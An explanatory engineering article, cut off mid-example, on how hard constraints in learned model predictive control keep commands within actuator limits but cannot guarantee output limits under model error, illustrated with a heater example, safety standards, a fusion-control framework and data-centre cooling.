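# Hard input and output constraints in learned model predictive control: what they guarantee and where they fail

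## What is a learned predictive controller, and what makes a constraint hard?

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer runs a machine by repeating a calculation at regular intervals. Each time, it takes measurements, uses a mathematical model to predict how the machine would respond to different settings over the next stretch of time, searches for the sequence of settings with the best predicted result, and applies only the first setting. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s for oil refineries and power plants. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) counted about 4,500 installations, based on figures that vendors supplied in 1999. Refining was the largest group, with smaller numbers in food processing, aerospace and cars.

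MPC is appealing largely because of how it handles limits. A valve can't open past fully open, and a vessel may be unsafe above a certain temperature. An engineer can write both limits into the calculation as constraints, and the search then accepts only settings that satisfy them. Learned MPC keeps the constraints but derives all or part of the prediction model from data. How well the constraints still protect the machine depends on the kind of quantity each one restricts.

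### The plant, and a heater as an example

In control engineering, the plant is the physical machine or process being controlled. An input is a quantity that the controller sets, such as heater power or a valve opening. An output is a measured quantity that the controller has to regulate or keep within limits, such as temperature or position. A disturbance is an influence on the plant that the controller does not set, such as a cold draught or a change in the raw material.

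The state is the set of quantities that, together with the future inputs and disturbances, determines the plant's future. For a swinging pendulum the angle alone is too little, because a pendulum passing through the vertical may be moving left or right; angle and speed together suffice. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as two equations:

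x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

Here k is the time step, x is the state, u the input, w the disturbance, y the output and v the measurement noise. The function f describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and h describes the sensor readings.

A small example will serve throughout. An electric heater warms a vessel. The input u is its power, anywhere from 0 to 10 kilowatts. The output y is the vessel's temperature, in degrees above the surrounding air, and it must not exceed 80. From one step to the next the temperature follows

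y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + b·u(k)

In each step the vessel loses one tenth of its excess temperature to the air and gains b degrees for every kilowatt. The temperature is the whole state, since nothing else about the past affects the future.

The true value of b is 1.2, but the controller uses a learned value of 1.0. For simplicity, the learned model has the correct factor of 0.9, so all of the model error (the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does) comes from b. At constant power, the temperature settles where heat gain equals heat loss, at y = 10·b·u. The learned model therefore predicts that 8 kilowatts will hold the vessel at 80 degrees.

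### The optimisation problem

At each step the controller solves an optimisation problem over a horizon, the number of future steps over which it predicts and optimises. The table lists the parts of the problem, first in general and then for the heater with a three-step horizon. A hat marks a quantity the model predicts, and Δu is the change in the input from one step to the next.

| Part | General form | Heater |
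|---|---|---|
| Cost to minimise | Σ q·(ŷ(k+j) − r)² + Σ s·Δu(k+j)² | Σ (ŷ(k+j) − 85)² |
| Model equation | x̂(k+j+1) = f̂(x̂(k+j), u(k+j)) | ŷ(k+j+1) = 0.9·ŷ(k+j) + 1.0·u(k+j) |
| Input limits | u_min ≤ u(k+j) ≤ u_max | 0 ≤ u(k+j) ≤ 10 |
| Rate limits | Δu_min ≤ Δu(k+j) ≤ Δu_max | none |
| Output limits | y_min ≤ ŷ(k+j) ≤ y_max | ŷ(k+j) ≤ 80 |

The cost is the sum of the squared distances between the predicted output and a target r, usually plus a term that penalises abrupt changes in the input. The weights q and s balance the two terms. Qin and Badgwell found that all the commercial products in their survey minimised approximately this sum, with further penalties for inputs that differ from a preferred resting value and for predicted outputs that exceed their limits.

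Limits on inputs and their rates of change come from the equipment. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) gives the example of a flow that cannot fall below zero or rise above what the pump and valve allow. A large valve also moves slowly, which limits how fast the flow can change. Output limits reflect how the owner wants to run the plant, such as keeping the product within its quality range or preventing a distillation column from flooding.

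The heater's target of 85 degrees is above its limit of 80, which resembles a common situation in industry. Qin and Badgwell point out that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several limits meet. A good industrial controller therefore has to hold the plant as close to its limits as it can without crossing them. One example would be a vessel in which the reaction runs faster when hot.

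How difficult the problem is to solve depends on the form of the model. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the problem is a quadratic program. It is convex, so any plan with no better neighbour is the best overall, and standard software finds it quickly. A nonlinear model, such as a neural network, generally makes the problem non-convex, and the software may then stop at a plan that has no better neighbour but is not the best overall.

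### One control cycle

The controller begins each cycle by taking a measurement and using it to determine the current state. From that state, the model predicts the outputs that any candidate sequence of inputs would produce. The solver searches for the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies all the constraints. The controller then applies the first input of that sequence, discards the rest, and repeats the cycle at the next sampling time.

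Garcia and Morshedi (1986), in *Quadratic Programming Solution of Dynamic Matrix Control (QDMC)*, describe a controller at Shell that held the temperatures in three zones of a pyrolysis furnace (a furnace that breaks down hydrocarbons by heat) by adjusting the fuel pressure in each zone. Every half minute, it predicted the temperatures over the next 30 half-minute steps and planned three moves for each of the three pressures. It applied only the first move for each pressure, so it used three of the nine values it computed.

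The controller carries out only the beginning of each plan and discards the rest so that it can use new measurements. If it carried out the whole plan, Seborg and colleagues explain, the later moves would be based on old measurements and would not correct for any disturbance that had arrived in the meantime. The method is also called receding-horizon control because the horizon moves forward with every new measurement.

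Many industrial controllers also compare the new measurement with the value the model predicted for that moment, and add the difference to every prediction over the horizon. Seborg and colleagues call this a bias correction. It assumes that whatever caused the last error will persist unchanged. The heater's controller starts each prediction from the measured temperature but makes no bias correction, which keeps the arithmetic in later examples short.

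### What a learned model can be

Engineers in this field have long fitted models to data. Most of the installations in Qin and Badgwell's survey used linear models from plant tests. In these tests, which can take 5 to 15 days, engineers step each input up and down, typically 8 to 15 times, while the plant runs around the clock and a computer records the outputs. Engineers now fit a wider variety of models and use them on a wider range of machines.

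Linear regression is the simplest kind. The model predicts the next output as a weighted sum of past inputs and outputs, and the fitting procedure picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the recorded data. When the state is measurable, the best weights have a closed form. Let the columns of M hold the recorded states and inputs, and the columns of X⁺ the states that followed. Then Θ = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹, provided the data vary enough for the inverse to exist. For the heater, Θ contains two numbers, 0.9 and the learned b. The step-response model, common in refineries, is closely related. Its coefficients record how far an output has moved one, two, three and more steps after a unit change in an input. Seborg and colleagues put the usual number of coefficients at 30 to 120.

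A neural network replaces the weighted sum with several layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function between layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared prediction error. A network can represent behaviour that no single linear equation captures, such as a vessel losing heat disproportionately fast when it is very hot. Some networks only change coordinates. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes deep Koopman models, in which one network converts the measurements into new variables that evolve according to a linear equation, and a second network converts the prediction back.

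A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the plant's behaviour at one operating point is related to its behaviour at another. The variance is usually small near recorded data and grows farther away. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process typically rises with the cube of the number of data points, whereas for linear regression it rises in proportion to that number.

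Engineers who already have a physical model can keep it and learn only what it leaves out. The prediction is then f̂ = f̂ₙ + f̂ₗ, where f̂ₙ comes from physics and f̂ₗ, which may be any of the models above, is learned from data. For a vessel, f̂ₙ could be an energy balance and f̂ₗ a small network that models the effect of worn insulation. In an ecological example from Drgoňa and colleagues, known equations describe how each species grows by itself, and a network models the unknown interactions between species.

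A controller can also skip the fitting and plan directly with recorded trajectories. It cuts one recording of the plant's inputs and outputs into overlapping windows of equal length. By Willems' fundamental lemma, if the plant is linear, unchanging and controllable, and the recorded input varied enough, every input–output sequence of that length that the plant can produce is a weighted sum of the windows. The controller searches for weights that make the start of the sum match the most recent measurements, which fixes the starting state, and uses the rest as its plan. The lemma assumes noise-free data, so with noisy recordings the windows no longer predict exactly. Schoellig and colleagues report that practitioners typically add correction terms and penalties to the problem to handle this.

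The solver receives limits of the same form whichever of these models the engineer picks. Only the table row that holds the model equation changes.

### Hard limits and what they restrict

A hard constraint is a limit that every solution of the optimisation problem must satisfy. The optimiser may exceed a soft constraint by an amount called the slack, which is penalised in the objective. Input limits are usually hard, but engineers often make output limits soft because a large disturbance may otherwise make the problem infeasible, meaning that no input sequence satisfies all its hard constraints.

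A hard constraint is one that the solver's answer must satisfy, which does not by itself guarantee that the plant will satisfy it. Seborg and colleagues introduce a hard constraint as one that "cannot be violated at any time". They then explain that output limits apply to the predicted output, since future values of the real one "are not available", and that modelling errors can therefore carry the real output past a limit even when the prediction stays within it. The two statements are consistent only if the first refers to the solver's answer.

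Machine-learning researchers also use "hard" and "soft" to describe constraints on the learned model itself. For Drgoňa and colleagues, a hard constraint in model learning is a law the model obeys exactly, such as conservation of energy, and a soft one is a penalty during training for breaking it. A model that conserves energy exactly can still have the wrong value for a heater's strength. From here on, "hard constraint" always means a limit in the controller's optimisation problem.

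An input limit restricts a number that the controller chooses, while an output limit restricts a number that the model predicts. If the solver returns 9.8 kilowatts, that is the power sent to the heater, and it lies between 0 and 10 however poor the model is. The real temperature, however, can violate its limit even when the predicted temperature satisfies it, because the real temperature depends on the plant's true b and its disturbances, and the solver has access to neither.

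Tests on the Shell furnace showed both sides of this in ordinary operation. In one test, the engineers moved two temperature targets by 3°F in opposite directions. The controller raised one fuel-pressure setting to its upper limit and held it there, and the temperatures reached their targets only after that limit was raised. In another test, unmeasured disturbances often drove the temperatures out of bounds, although the problem also included temperature limits. The controller then brought them back smoothly. Garcia and Morshedi attribute the violations to the severity of the disturbances. Their controller also checked the temperature limits only from the third or fifth predicted step onwards, which left some room for violations.

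An imperfect learned model can also lead a controller to violate a constraint. Schoellig and colleagues simulate a car crossing hilly ground under a speed limit. The controller uses a Gaussian process that has learned the shape of the terrain from incomplete measurements. When the controller requires only that the predicted speed stay below the limit, the car's actual speed exceeds it.

The furnace controller was one of those that brought hard limits into industrial use. The first predictive controllers, in the 1970s, either checked limits during an improvised search or, like Shell's original dynamic matrix control, solved a least-squares problem without limits. Around 1980 Shell's engineers made the controller add an equation whenever a planned input came close to its bound. They presented the version with explicit limits and a quadratic program at a conference in 1983 and published the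 full paper in 1986. Rawlings (2013), in the lecture *Model Predictive Control*, regards hard input limits as the one feature that set industrial MPC apart from the optimal-control theory of the time, which used a fixed formula worked out in advance.

### The heater's first cycle

Suppose the thermometer reads 78 degrees above the surrounding air. The learned model predicts that without power the vessel would cool to 0.9 × 78 = 70.2 degrees by the next step, and that each kilowatt would add one degree.

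Without limits, the controller would go straight to its target of 85 degrees. That would take 14.8 kilowatts, which the heater cannot deliver. The input limit cuts the power to 10 kilowatts, which gives a predicted temperature of 80.2 degrees. That is 0.2 degrees above the output limit, so the controller cuts another 0.2 kilowatts. The first planned input is therefore 9.8 kilowatts, and the first predicted temperature is 70.2 + 9.8 = 80 degrees.

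The second step starts from the model's own prediction of 80 degrees. Without heating, the vessel would cool to 72, so 8 kilowatts are needed to bring it back to 80. The third step is the same. The plan is therefore 9.8, 8 and 8 kilowatts, with a predicted temperature of 80 degrees at every step. The output limit raises the cost to 3 × (80 − 85)² = 75. With the input limit alone, the cost would have been about 32, and the predicted temperature would have climbed to nearly 84 by the third step.

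All the constraints hold, because the powers lie between 0 and 10 kilowatts and no predicted temperature exceeds 80 degrees. The controller sends the first power, 9.8 kilowatts, to the heater and discards the other two. The learned model predicts that the thermometer will read exactly 80 degrees at the next step.

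## Why are constraints used to keep machines within safe limits?

An engineer chose the heater's limit of 80 degrees, and the vessel would survive higher temperatures. Engineers usually start from the point at which a machine is damaged and then set several lower limits, each with its own response. These limits define the safe operating envelope, the range of inputs and outputs within which the engineers judge the machine safe to run. A predictive controller's constraints are normally the innermost of these limits.

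### From the damage limit down to the controller's limit

Suppose the lining of the heater's vessel starts to crack at 110 degrees above the surrounding air. An engineer might then choose these levels:

| Level | Degrees above the air | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Damage limit | 110 | The lining cracks |
| Trip level | 100 | A separate switch cuts the heater's power |
| Alarm level | 90 | An alarm calls the operator |
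| Controller's limit | 80 | The solver accepts no plan with a higher predicted temperature |

The spacing between the limits depends on how fast the temperature can rise and how long each response takes. If the heater sticks at its full 10 kilowatts when the vessel is at 90 degrees, the next four readings are 93, 95.7, 98.1 and 100.3, so the operator has just under four steps to act before the trip. If the switch then needs two steps to break the circuit, a vessel at 100 degrees reaches 103.8 before the heater turns off. That leaves about six degrees for errors in the thermometer and in the estimate of where cracking starts.

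These figures use the true value of b, 1.2, at which full power would eventually bring the vessel to 120 degrees. With the learned value of 1.0, the calculated temperature would never pass 100 degrees, and the trip would look unnecessary. Engineers therefore need to set damage and trip levels using design data and physical tests that do not depend on the controller's learned model.

Large steam turbines have similar layers. A turbine that drives a two-pole generator on a 60-hertz grid normally turns at 3,600 revolutions per minute (rpm), and a governor holds it there. A separate overspeed trip typically shuts the steam valves at about 110 per cent of that speed, or 3,960 rpm. Manufacturers commonly spin the rotor to 120 per cent, or 4,320 rpm, to prove it holds together. The trip has to come well below the tested speed because steam that has already passed the valves keeps accelerating the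 rotor after they close. When a generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, the turbine can reach the trip level within seconds, so an alarm and an operator are of little use.

### The case for constraints

One attraction of a constraint is that it states a limit in the engineer's own units. A safety engineer can compare "at most 80 degrees" with the vessel's data sheet without knowing anything about the learned model, and the number stays the same when someone retrains the model. Di Cairano (2012), in *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications*, gives a more elaborate example, an electromagnetic actuator that moves an engine valve. Its armature has to land softly on a coil, so the controller limits the armature's speed v:

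−ε − β(d − x) ≤ v ≤ ε + β(d − x)

Here x is the armature's position and d is the coil's position. The permitted speed falls linearly with the remaining distance and equals ε on contact. An engineer can therefore check whether the parts can tolerate ε, the highest permitted landing speed.

Di Cairano also argues that predictive controllers are easier to test than some alternatives. With a fixed model, the same state always leads to the same input, so testers can work through a list of states. An adaptive controller, which changes itself as it runs, requires tests over whole histories of states. A learned controller therefore has this advantage only while its model stays fixed, because further learning may change the input it chooses for a given state.

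A hard constraint also prevents the controller from trading the limit off against performance. Suppose the heater's controller had no output limit and added a penalty of λ(ŷ − 80)² to its objective whenever the predicted temperature exceeded 80 degrees. With the target at 85, the temperature that minimized the objective for a warm vessel would be (85 + 80λ)/(1 + λ). That is 82.5 degrees for λ = 1 and 80.5 for λ = 9, and it stays slightly above 80 however large λ becomes. A penalty proportional to the excess, rather than its square, keeps the planned temperature at 80 if its weight is at least 10, but the weight would have to be at least 20 if the operators raised the target to 90. A hard constraint keeps the planned temperature at 80 for either target, with no weight to adjust.

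Qin and Badgwell trace the economic argument to Richalet and colleagues, who developed one of the first industrial predictive controllers in the 1970s. Richalet's group pointed out that the money comes from moving the target closer to a limit once the output is steady enough, and that steadier outputs bring little benefit by themselves. If the vessel's temperature swings by 5 degrees either way, the operators have to aim for 75 to stay below 80. If it swings by 1 degree, they can aim for 79. Richalet and colleagues reported a gain of $150,000 a year from a distillation column in a refinery, and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in a PVC plant.

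Wide safety margins still cost money. Evonik reported in November 2026 that operators of its plants for 1-butene, a chemical raw material, often keep margins to protect product quality, which raises energy use. Its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno trained AI models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios to find more efficient settings. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about six per cent. The software recommends settings, and an operator decides whether to use them.

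Constraints can also save resources when the limits move. Di Cairano describes a simulated spacecraft that docks with a rotating platform and has to stay inside a cone in which the platform's sensors can detect it. The cone turns with the platform. Because the controller predicted where the cone would be, the manoeuvre used up to 20 per cent less fuel.

All of these gains come from running close to a limit, which leaves less room for model error. Engineers therefore do not rely on the controller alone for protection.

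### What stands beneath the controller

Qin and Badgwell place MPC in the middle of a hierarchy of control functions that serve production. In their typical plant, a site-wide optimiser runs every day and optimisers for individual units run every hour. The predictive controller runs every minute and passes its decisions to simple feedback loops, which adjust flows, pressures, temperatures and levels every second.

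Protection against accidents comes from separate equipment. An interlock is a device that blocks or forces an action when a set condition occurs, such as a switch that cuts the power above a certain temperature. A safety instrumented system does this with its own sensors, logic unit, and valves or switches. For the heater, it could consist of a second thermometer and a relay that opens a second switch at 100 degrees. The relay compares a measured temperature, not a predicted one, with a fixed number, so an error in the learned model doesn't affect when it opens the switch.

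The relay also acts only after the temperature has reached the trip level, and its only response is to stop the process. A stop interrupts production, and restarting a large plant can be slow and hazardous. Operators therefore want a controller that rarely brings the plant near a trip.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) tested language models as supervisors of an industrial process during abnormal situations. It counted every interlock trip as a failure, even though the interlock had worked as intended. Under basic regulatory control, the plant stayed within all its hard constraints in 24 of 39 test episodes and tripped in the other 15. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as supervisor, it stayed within them in all 39.

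A separate program checked every action the language model proposed. It tested whether the action was within its permitted range and rate of change, then simulated the next six hours. The range and rate checks need no model of the plant. The simulation used a nominal model that left out the actual disturbance, so it could approve an action that would violate a constraint under that disturbance.

### Why the standards keep the two apart

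Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when needed. IEC 61511, the international functional safety standard for the process industries, calls for a safety instrumented system separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in the control system cannot disable the protection. An owner can combine the two only if the control system meets the standard's requirements.

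One reason is that the accident rate depends on how often the plant needs a safety function as well as how often that function fails. The standard grades safety functions by how often they may fail on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the plant needs the function to act. At the second of its four levels, a function must fail on fewer than one demand in 100. Suppose the heater's trip fails once in 100 demands, and the vessel reaches the trip level once every ten years. The expected accident rate is then one in 1,000 years. If a poor learned model causes the vessel to reach the trip level every year, the rate rises to one in 100 years, even though the trip is unchanged.

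The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the trip fail independently. If both relied on the same thermometer and it stuck at 78 degrees, the controller would keep heating and the trip would never act. A learned controller also changes more often than a relay, because engineers retrain its model, alter its targets and update its solver. If the safety function ran in the same software, they would have to verify it again after each change.

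IEC 61511 also allows an owner to count an ordinary control system as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless the system meets the standard. This limit would normally apply to a temperature constraint inside a learned controller, however reliably the solver satisfies it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, discusses both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. A learned predictive controller with an independent trip is an example of the second. Engineers then need to show that the trip works, which they can do without proving anything about the neural network.

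### European law on safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that six high-risk categories require an outside assessment body. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions.

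The regulation also changes the risk assessment, which must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, according to a passage quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions. A controller that keeps learning after delivery fits this description. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" also covers a model that engineers fit once and then freeze. A manufacturer can avoid this question by leaving the safety function to a conventional relay, so that the learned part performs none.

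The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules on AI again when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Without it, machinery would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for up to about 18 months.

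The same law narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation, with no bearing on safety. A system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. This matters for learned MPC, which is usually used to optimise production but could overheat a vessel if it failed. The new article does not specify whether the assessor should take the independent trip into account when judging that failure. With a working trip, the plant might lose only a day's production.

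### Official guidance on AI in industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance applies to operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, and concentrates on machine learning and language models.

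Its advice largely follows the layered approach. Operators should set safe operating bounds and decide in advance the thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. Every process that relies on AI should be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual operation. The agencies also want operators to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail. Language models, they write, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Under this advice, the language-model supervisor with the perfect record in 39 episodes would still need its interlocks.

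Two of CISA's recommendations are harder to reconcile with fast learned control. The first is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person cannot approve each command from a controller that acts many times a second, so the fallback has to be automatic. CISA also suggests that, as operators gain experience, safety thresholds in software can shift from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection. This may catch subtler faults, but it gives up some of the transparency of fixed limits, since an auditor can check a number such as 100 against a data sheet far more easily than the output of an anomaly detector.

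### A learned controller on a fusion machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine an extremely hot gas called a plasma. Researchers at Princeton have developed PACMAN, a control framework for tokamaks, and tested it on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) quotes Andy Rothstein, one of PACMAN's developers, as saying that a focused human operator responds within seconds. PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds.

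*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes several controllers that run in this framework. One is a learned predictive controller that adjusts the plasma's density and rotation at 33 points from its centre to its edge. A neural network first takes 4 milliseconds to convert the measurements into about ten variables that evolve roughly linearly. A quadratic program then takes up to 10 milliseconds to calculate the power and torque of the neutral particle beams, the microwave power and the voltage of the gas valves.

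The quadratic program takes the hardware limits of these actuators as inputs, so the learned controller plans within them. A final stage of PACMAN then clamps every command between a minimum and a maximum before sending it on. This stage covers the beams, the microwaves, the gas valves, the mirrors that aim the microwaves, and the currents in certain magnetic coils. Users set both bounds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

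DIII-D's control system also enforces many of the limits at lower levels, outside PACMAN. For example, an algorithm there can reject a request for too much total beam power. These lower levels resemble the layers beneath an industrial controller. However, Rothstein and colleagues describe them as parts of the plasma control system, not as an independent safety system of the kind IEC 61511 requires.

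The listed limits all apply to actuators. The predictive controller has targets for density and rotation but no upper or lower bounds on them. The clamps can therefore prevent excessive valve voltages, but they cannot ensure that the plasma's density stays within given limits.

PACMAN also withholds commands when it detects a problem. If an essential measurement is missing or faulty, the controller that depends on it computes nothing in that cycle. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, the final stage sends neither and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues chose this behaviour to protect the machine, but they acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest a future version could instead start a planned shutdown of the plasma.

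## How are actuator limits imposed, and what do they guarantee?

An actuator is a device, such as a heater, fan or valve, that carries out a controller's commands. Engineers have several ways to keep those commands within the actuator's range and maximum rate of change. All of them work no matter how wrong the model is, but none ensures that the plant responds safely.

### Three ways to keep a command within its limits

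The most direct way is to write the limits into the quadratic program, as the heater's controller already does for its range. Suppose the power may also change by at most 2 kilowatts per step. The solver then accepts only plans that also satisfy, at every step of the horizon,

−2 ≤ u(k+j) − u(k+j−1) ≤ 2

In the rate limit for the first planned step, the earlier power is the last one the controller sent. If that was 6 kilowatts, the next command must be between 4 and 8 kilowatts. The range and rate limits are both linear in the planned powers, and neither contains b, 0.9 or any other number from the model.

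A simpler way is clipping. The controller first calculates a command without regard to the limits and then replaces it with the nearest permitted value:

u = max(u_min, min(u_max, u_free))

The final stage of Princeton's PACMAN clips every command to the actuator's limits. Clipping takes one line of code, but it does not adjust the other inputs to compensate. Suppose two heaters warm a vessel that needs 14 kilowatts in total, and a small penalty on power favours an even split. Without limits, the best plan is 7 and 7. If the first heater can deliver only 5, clipping gives 5 and 7, which is 2 kilowatts short. A quadratic program that includes the limit gives 5 and about 9.

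The third way is to write the input as a bounded function of a free variable z. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, suits this because it lies between −1 and 1 for every real number. With Δ as the largest permitted change,

u(k+j) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(k+j−1) + Δ·tanh(z(k+j))))

If the last power was 6 kilowatts and Δ is 2, then z = 0.5 gives 6.92 kilowatts and z = 50 gives 8. The clip keeps the result in range. If the previous command was in range, clipping cannot break the rate limit, because it can only move the new command closer to the previous one.

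The search runs over z, which has no limits, so an engineer can use the simple gradient methods that train neural networks. Every z corresponds to a permitted command, so the search can stop early and still return one. But tanh is almost flat far from zero (at z = 3 its slope is about a hundredth of its slope at zero), so the search can become slow when the best plan uses nearly the full rate. Engineers can put the same function at the end of a neural network that replaces the solver.

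### Why a wrong model cannot break an input limit

In all three methods, the set of permitted plans depends only on the limits and the last command. The model determines which of those plans has the lowest predicted cost. A bad model can therefore make the controller choose a bad plan, but not one that violates the limits. For example, if the learned b were negative, the controller would turn the heater up when the vessel was too hot, but every command would still lie between 0 and 10 kilowatts.

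When input limits are the only constraints, the optimization problem always has a solution if the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound, the rate limits allow the input to stay unchanged, and the last command lies within the range. Repeating the last command at every step then satisfies all the limits. The same argument applies at the next step, so the problem is recursively feasible, meaning that if it has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

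An operator can accidentally break the third condition by lowering an actuator's maximum too quickly. Suppose a heater is running at 9 kilowatts, with a rate limit of 2 kilowatts per step, when the operator lowers its maximum from 10 to 5. The rate limit requires the next command to be at least 7, but the new maximum requires it to be at most 5, so the quadratic program is infeasible. The tanh formula would return 5 and break the rate limit without warning. Lowering the maximum by 2 kilowatts per step avoids the conflict.

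### Google's server floor in 2018

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned controller that cooled a server floor in a large commercial data centre. Many dozens of air-handling units cooled the servers' hot exhaust air with chilled water and blew it into the cold aisles, from which the servers draw air. The controller set each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening. The main outputs it regulated were the cold-aisle temperatures and the difference in air pressure between the hot and cold aisles, which keeps cool air flowing through the servers.

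The model was linear and used 30-second steps. It predicted each reading from the previous five steps of measurements and commands, plus the latest server power and water temperature. The engineers used the floor plan to simplify the model, making each reading depend only on nearby units and giving parts of the floor with the same layout the same coefficients.

At the start, the model predicted that nothing would ever change. To collect data, the system varied every fan and valve at random for three hours:

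u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)), with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ

The engineers took the permitted ranges from historical data. They also limited the size of each change, because large changes may wear out the hardware. During these hours the input limits protected the equipment even without a usable model. They protected server temperatures only indirectly, to the extent that previously safe fan and valve settings remained safe under the current load and water temperature.

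The three hours of random data were more useful than a week of ordinary operating records. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model fitted to their records could learn this fixed relationship instead of the effect of the valve. A third model used three hours of data from a controller that always applied the best command according to its current model. Lazic and colleagues then used each model to control the floor for about a day. Counting only readings close to their targets, the average control cost was 110.2 with the random data, 117.9 with the historical data and 140.4 with the third set, although the water was somewhat warmer in the third test.

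Every 30 seconds, the controller minimised the squared distances of temperature and pressure from their targets, plus a penalty on fan speed and valve opening. It used the tanh formula to enforce the range and rate limits. Each optimisation had about 1,200 variables and finished well before the next step.

The engineers wanted to keep temperature and pressure close to their upper bounds without exceeding them, but the optimisation problem included both variables only in the cost function and did not constrain them. The cost function penalised a temperature half a degree above the target as much as one half a degree below it. Protecting the servers therefore depended on where the engineers set the targets and how closely the controller followed them.

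The engineers ran the new controller for a day under the old temperature rule and compared it with a week of the old control. In both cases, about 74 per cent of the readings were within a narrow band around both targets (±0.25°C for temperature). The table gives the average control cost within that band.

| Entering water | Server load, share of maximum | Old controllers | Learned MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
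| 20.5°C or below | 0.7 or below | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | 0.7 or below | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The old controllers did better on the learned controller's quadratic objective when the water was cool and the load was low, and the learned controller did better otherwise. Overall, the learned controller reduced the objective by 17.9 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this figure as the cost reduction at Google, but the financial saving was 6 per cent under the same temperature rule as the old controllers, and 9.3 per cent when the learned controller regulated the cold aisles directly.

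### How data centres control cooling now

Google put another learned system in charge of cooling at several data centres in the same year. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that chose new settings every five minutes. The software checked each choice against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. The engineers kept the system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings, which still averaged around 30 per cent.

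Reinforcement learning, which finds a control rule by trial and error, has since become common in this field. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a rule trained in a physics-based simulator that sets a single input, the supply fans' airflow. In a pilot, it cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and temperatures stayed within their specified range. By August 2026 the company had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). But most of its newest AI data centres cool their chips with liquid in a closed loop.

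Learned control of liquid cooling is less established. *LC-Opt*, a 2025 benchmark, was created because most liquid cooling systems still ran on fixed rules. Vendors including Phaidra now sell learning agents that adjust the coolant supply. MPC also remains in use, and *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites its successful use with physics-based models in chiller plants. Savings are hard to compare across these systems. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

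*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had each of its actions corrected before use. It had far fewer temperature violations than controllers trained with penalties for overheating. However, correcting an action to prevent overheating is harder than clipping it to a range, because it requires a way to tell which actions will overheat the servers.

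### When no permitted input can save the plant

For a stable plant such as the heater, limits on the input also bound the output. At full power the vessel approaches 120 degrees, and it can't get hotter than that unless something else heats it. But its lining cracks at 110, so the heater's power limit alone doesn't protect it.

An engineer could instead cap the power to keep the vessel from passing 80 degrees. With the true b of 1.2, the cap would be 80/12, or about 6.7 kilowatts. With the learned b of 1.0, the engineer would set it at 8 kilowatts, which would let the vessel reach 96 degrees. The controller would never exceed either cap, but whether the cap protects the vessel still depends on the model.

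An unstable plant is one that moves away from its resting point by itself, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. Take a plant with a single state x that follows

x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) + u(k), with −1 ≤ u(k) ≤ 1

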